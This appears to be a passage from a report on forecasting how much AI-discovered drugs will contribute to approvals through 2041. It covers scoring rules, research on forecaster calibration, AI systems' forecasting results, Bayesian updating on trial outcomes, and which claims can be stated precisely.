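Regulation adds uncertainty. Some panelists thought the Trump administration would speed up approvals by deregulating, while others thought disruption at the FDA would slow them down. Faster reviews would have a limited effect because a review takes less than a year. Changes to the evidence that regulators require could matter much more, since they would affect how long trials take.

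Funding can change quickly too, but industry insiders expect only a modest increase. The TD Cowen survey reported by Axios found that the number of new drug development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. If the success rate stayed the same, 10% more programmes would mean about 10% more approvals roughly a decade later, which is small compared with a sixfold range.

Unclear definitions are a poor reason for a wide range, because forecasters can fix them without learning anything about medicine. *Beyond Legacy Tools* (Buvailo and Kucheriavyi, 2025) found no robust definition even of an AI drug discovery company. The institute could ask its question twice, once counting any significant use of machine learning and once counting only molecules designed with tools from after 2022. If the experts' ranges became much narrower, the unclear definition would explain much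 of the original width.

A forecaster's incentives are a reason to distrust a vague or bold prediction, but they don't make the future itself less certain. A drug company that promises a cure by a certain date can disappoint patients and investors, so it has good reason to be vague. A company that needs to raise money or attract researchers has a reason to sound confident. Hassabis and Amodei both lead such companies, although they also see unreleased systems that outside sceptics don't. LEAP's accuracy prizes encourage honest forecasts, but a prize that depends on drug sales in 2040 is probably too distant to have much influence.

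### Wide ranges and vague words

A wide numerical range can still be wrong, and researchers can measure by how much. For a range that should contain the outcome half the time, a common score is

width + 4 × distance by which the outcome misses the range

As with the Brier score, lower is better. The first term penalises ranges that are too wide, and the second penalises ranges that miss. The table compares the panel's range for 2030 with that of an imaginary, more confident forecaster:

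| Actual share in 2030 | Panel: 2.4% to 15.7% | Confident forecaster: 4% to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 + 4 × 1.4 = 18.9 | 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 |
| 6% | 13.3 | 4 |
| 20% | 13.3 + 4 × 4.3 = 30.5 | 4 + 4 × 12 = 52 |

The panel does better if the share turns out to be high, but its caution makes it do worse in the other two cases. The sales figures should show by early 2031 whether the caution was worthwhile.

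Many public statements about AI and medicine are too vague for such a calculation. Amgen's *How AI Is Changing Drug Discovery* (2026) says that AI and related tools "have the potential to support the discovery and development of future medicines." That would be true even if they never contributed to an approval. GESDA's *Drug discovery*, an outlook from a Geneva science foundation, gives a deadline but doesn't say how many trials it covers or what their results will be. It expects that within five years trials of the first AI-designed drugs will "begin to yield mid-term results".

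Hassabis has made both precise and vague forecasts. It was easy to see that Isomorphic had missed its 2025 date for a first trial, because the forecast named an event and a year. "Maybe within the next decade or so" has no probability and no firm deadline. If doctors could cure half of today's incurable diseases by 2040, his supporters and critics could quote him accurately and still disagree about whether he was nearly right or wrong.

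## What calibration is realistic, and how to check it

Anyone can avoid being wrong about 2041 by giving a very wide range. A narrower range is safe only to the extent that forecasting skill lasts that far ahead, and most of the evidence about skill comes from questions about the next few months.

### Skill over months

From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. Its volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics and economics, and some first took a short course on probability and base rates. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that such training improved accuracy by 8% to 12%, and that selecting the most accurate forecasters,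 known as superforecasters, improved it by 25% to 40%. If those percentages apply to the Brier score, a group averaging 0.20 would improve to about 0.18 with training, while superforecasters would average between 0.12 and 0.15. A drug company that wanted better forecasts would gain more from keeping scores and listening to its best forecasters than from training everyone.

The project also learned how to combine forecasts. In a talk for the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock described giving extra weight to the best individuals and then "extremizing" the average, which means moving it away from 50%. A common formula is

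pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1. With a = 2, an average of 66% becomes 79%. The idea is that each person holds back because they know only part of the evidence. If they know different parts, the group as a whole has reason to be more confident than its average member. If everyone has read the same three press releases, it doesn't. People who forecast AI-discovered drugs mostly rely on the same few trials, so extremizing their average would be risky.

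Most of the project's forecasts were about events one to six months away, according to Open Philanthropy. That is long enough to cover the FDA's decision on zasocitinib, but too short to cover a typical trial from start to finish.

*The knowability of the future*, a much larger study by a team under Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University, examined about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), summarizing the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, writes that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. That is an average across fields, though, and Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Israeli science site Hayadan that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology and military conflict and underestimated them in elections.

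Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI capabilities, although they tend to overestimate progress in other technologies. Raising every technology forecast to correct for the surprises in AI would probably make forecasts for other technologies worse.

### Skill over five to twenty-five years

Tetlock also has some of the very few long-range forecasts that came with probabilities. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about whether borders would change. By 2022 the last of these forecasts had come due, and Tetlock and colleagues could score them:

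| Subject | Share that changed within 25 years | Brier score from always forecasting that share | Specialists' Brier score at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The comparison in the third column is hard to beat, because nobody in 1997 knew what share would change. The specialists still beat it, although they spent only about a minute on each country.

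Specialised knowledge helped only on the nuclear questions. Averaged over all horizons, nuclear specialists scored 0.034 and other educated forecasters 0.057 (lower is better), but on borders the specialists did slightly worse than the others (0.097 against 0.092). Error also grew two and a half times as fast with the horizon on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. One explanation Tetlock and colleagues consider is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has an equally good theory of secession. Similarly, in drug development the order and length of trials are well understood, but whether a new target matters in a disease often isn't.

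Calibration was good on both subjects, with a typical gap of only about 5 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. But 65% of the answers were zero, mostly for events that never happened, so the result shows mainly that people can recognise very unlikely events. It is weaker evidence about whether events they call 40% likely over ten years happen 40% of the time.

Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, most at 25 years. A more complex method designed to combine different pieces of information did best at five and ten years, but a simple average was slightly better at 25, perhaps because disagreements at that horizon were mostly noise. This is another reason not to push a forecast for 2041 closer to 0% or 100%.

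The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period got longer. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the FDA will stop requiring animal tests for most new drugs within five years, and sees no reason for that chance to change in later five-year periods, should give 27% for fifteen years (1 − 0.9³).

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, describing the exercise as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' advantage depends on a few events. The study supports long-range forecasts of medical quantities that change slowly, such as the yearly number of new drugs, but offers little support for forecasts about AI, which changes fast.

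### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, on a scale where zero is a tie and a negative score means the AI team did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
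| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a separate benchmark. Five months earlier, the median superforecaster on the institute's panel had expected AI to beat that benchmark by 2028.

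None of this establishes skill at forecasting ten years ahead. A typical Metaculus question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter, and a forecaster could start from the previous quarter's number. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions settled so far on the institute's benchmark were also mostly short-range and rich in data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but anyone can check the questions. Professional forecasters have no measured record at ten years either, so matching them over a few months doesn't show that an AI system can forecast that far ahead.

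Researchers can't check a current AI model's calibration by giving it the questions people were asking in 2016, because its training data include the answers. They could train a new model only on text written before 2016, but they would then be testing a different and probably weaker forecaster.

### Why long-range calibration is hard to test

Suppose that one forecaster's 80% intervals contain 80% of the outcomes, and an overconfident forecaster's contain only 65%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent forecasts needed to tell these two people apart is

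n = [(1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 62

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. The required number of forecasts depends heavily on the size of the error. Sixteen would be enough to detect the error if a forecaster's intervals contained only half the outcomes, but it would take over 500 if they contained 75%.

A doctor who estimates survival times can collect sixty or so forecasts in a year or two. But someone who starts in 2027 and makes ten independent ten-year forecasts each year will make the sixty-second in 2033 and learn the result in 2043. With fifteen-year forecasts, the test would end in 2048.

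Independence is an even bigger obstacle. Forecasts about AI and drugs share causes: a single change in AI progress, funding or FDA policy could make dozens of them wrong in the same direction. If every pair of results has a correlation ρ, then n forecasts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones:

| Correlation between results | What 60 forecasts are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
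|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | No limit |
| 0.05 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

Nobody knows the true correlation, but even 0.05 would make the test impossible, no matter how many questions the forecaster answered about AI-discovered drugs. Adding questions about elections or the weather would restore independence, but the results would be weaker evidence of the forecaster's judgement about medicine.

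Two partial checks are available sooner. The first is to score the same person on some of the hundreds of questions that resolve in a year or two, such as whether a trial will finish enrolling on time or a named drug will pass Phase 2. Someone who is badly calibrated at one year is unlikely to do better at ten, though good short-range calibration doesn't guarantee good long-range calibration.

The other check is whether a forecaster's revisions average about zero across many questions, as a well-calibrated forecaster's should. A forecaster who now gives 30% to an event in 2041 but expects to give 40% next year should give 40% now. Forecasts of AI progress seem to fail this check. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and OpenAI's proof appeared in September.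 He adds that some experts dispute that anything is systematically wrong. Still, a forecaster who has had to raise their estimates of AI several years in a row should consider raising them further now.

### Building a forecast in steps

Forecasters can't yet prove that their fifteen-year forecasts are calibrated, but they can avoid several known errors. Suppose a forecaster is asked how many of every 100 AI-discovered drugs that enter Phase 1 in 2030 will win approval. At the present median pace, the successful ones would be approved around 2040. The forecaster must first define what counts as AI-discovered.

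Calibration starts with the base rate. Across the industry, 6.7 of every 100 candidates that enter Phase 1 win approval. That rate rules out many claims about AI and medicine, unless the people making them can explain which part of the rate will change.

Splitting the question by stage shows where the explanation would have to come from. AI-enabled programmes have recently passed Phase 1 about 75% of the time, against 47% for the industry. If the later stages keep their usual rates, the estimate becomes

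0.75 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.918 ≈ 0.106

or 10.6 approvals per hundred. The split also makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who say 7 and 11 may differ only about whether the Phase 1 advantage is real.

Next, the forecaster makes a separate estimate for each possible course of AI progress and gives each course a probability. The weights below are illustrative:

| What AI can do by about 2030 | Weight | Phase 2 success | Phase 3 success | Approvals per 100 |
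|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose targets no better than now | 50% | 28% | 55% | 10.6 |
| Choose targets somewhat better | 35% | 42% | 55% | 15.9 |
| Predict patients' responses well | 15% | 60% | 70% | 28.9 |

The weighted average is 15.2. If AI then advances quickly and the forecaster changes the weights to 20%, 40% and 40%, the average rises to 20 without any need to rethink the medical estimates. Someone who knows a lot about trials but little about AI can fill in the last three columns and use someone else's weights.

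Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. If approvals are higher in worlds where AI advances quickly, some of the increase may come from investors paying for larger trials, not from better molecules. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting approvals, but a company deciding how much to spend on AI needs to know what AI itself causes. Forecasters should also be careful about delegating conditional forecasts to an AI system. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander interviewed thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters.

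The calculation so far uses one model, whose structure could be wrong. A second model might assume that AI will do no more for overall productivity than earlier advances did, which would leave the estimate at 6.7. Giving the two models equal weight produces an estimate of about 11. The forecaster should combine the full ranges as well as the averages, because an average of 11 doesn't show that 29 is possible. Both models also use the same industry success rates, so their agreement on those rates isn't extra evidence.

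### Updating on Phase 2 results

The last step is to decide how much new results should change the forecast. The beta distribution makes this simple for a success rate. Its two parameters behave like counts of past successes and failures, and its mean is the first parameter divided by their sum. A forecaster who expects about 30% of AI-discovered drugs to pass Phase 2, with about as much confidence as ten earlier trials would give, can start from Beta(3, 7).

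Suppose that 20 more drugs finish Phase 2, and 8 succeed. The forecaster adds 8 to the first parameter and 12 to the second, which gives Beta(11, 19):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Beta(3, 7) | Beta(11, 19) |
| Mean success rate | 30% | 37% |
| 80% interval | 13% to 49% | 26% to 48% |
| Approvals per 100 entering Phase 1 | 11.4 | 13.9 |

The observed rate was 40%, but the estimate rises only to 37% because it still gives weight to the earlier belief. The lower end of the range has risen, making very poor success rates unlikely, while the upper end has hardly moved. The result wouldn't prove that AI helps, since at the industry's usual success rate of 28%, eight or more successes in 20 trials would happen about one time in six.

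The answer depends on how strongly the forecaster held the earlier belief. Someone who started from Beta(30, 70), as if they had already seen a hundred trials, would move only to 32%. If the 20 drugs share targets or methods and provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, the estimate is 35%. If instead companies quietly dropped five other drugs that had failed, it is 31%. The four successes in ten known by the end of 2023 may already have influenced the starting belief, in which case the forecaster should update only on later results, to avoid counting trials twice.

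### What could move the forecast from 2027 to 2029

Several results due in the next three years will settle short-range questions, but only some of them should change a forecast for 2036 or 2041:

| Expected date | Result or decision | What it should change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | FDA decision on zasocitinib | The date of the first approval under a loose definition, and little else |
| 2027 | Whether Isomorphic Labs has started its delayed first trial | How quickly new design tools lead to candidates |
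| Early 2028 | Sales figures for LEAP's question about 2027 | How far to trust the panel's later ranges |
| Late 2028 to early 2029 | Phase 3 results for GB-0895 | The number of approvals by 2031 |
| October 2029 | Phase 3 results for rentosertib | Whether AI can find useful new targets |
| 2027 to 2029 | Phase 2 results for other AI-discovered drugs | Success rates in forecasts for 2036 and 2041 |

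Rentosertib will probably attract the most attention, since AI found both its target and its molecule, but one trial can't show much about a whole method. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be good or average at finding targets, and gives the drug a 65% chance of success in the first case and 45% in the second. A success should raise the probability that AI is good at finding targets from 50% to 59% (0.65 / (0.65 + 0.45)), and a failure should lower it to 39%.

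The Phase 2 results will arrive a few at a time and get less coverage, but together they will be more informative. A change in the length of trials would also be more informative. If the median time from first human dose to approval fell from ten years to eight by 2029, drugs that enter Phase 1 in 2028 could typically reach patients by the end of 2036, and a ten-year forecast would have to include them. Final FDA rules on replacing animal tests would matter less, because most of the delay comes after animal testing.

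Before each result comes in, forecasters should write down how much each possible outcome would change their estimates. Otherwise they can easily explain away a failed trial as bad luck and accept a successful one as proof.

### Which claims can be precise

A range is narrow here if its top is at most about 1.5 times its bottom, and wide if its top is several times its bottom. Some claims depend so heavily on untested tools or new rules that even a wide range would be mostly guesswork. For those, a forecaster can describe a scenario and its consequences, but shouldn't attach a precise probability.

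A five-year forecast of the total number of new drugs worldwide can have a narrow range. The IQVIA Institute's forecast implies 350 to 400, and a sensible 80% interval, allowing for some surprises, would be 320 to 430. A forecast of how many of those drugs will be AI-discovered needs a proportionally wider range, because the results of two or three trials could double or halve the number.

The prediction that at least one AI-discovered drug will be approved within ten years is fairly safe, if "AI-discovered" is defined loosely. If zasocitinib has a 92% chance of approval and GB-0895 a 50% chance, and the two are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one is approved, even before counting drugs in earlier trials. The share of new drugs that AI will discover is much less certain, because it depends on Phase 2 results that nobody has yet. At fifteen years, uncertainty about AI progress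 affects almost every claim about its role in medicine. LEAP's middle range for 2040 spans a factor of six.

| Horizon | Narrow range, or a probability near 0% or 100% | Wide range | Scenario only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, to the end of 2031 | Total number of new drugs; whether a project that starts now can reach approval at the usual pace | Number of AI-discovered drugs approved, under a fixed definition; their Phase 2 success rate | Emergency-style trial rules for ordinary diseases |
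| Ten years, to the end of 2036 | At least one approved AI-discovered drug, under a loose definition | AI-discovered drugs' share of approvals; median length of development | Medical effects of AI tools that first appear in the 2030s |
| Fifteen years, to the end of 2041 | No claim about how much AI contributes | AI-discovered drugs' share of sales; approvals per hundred candidates | Cures for most diseases; approval without large human trials |
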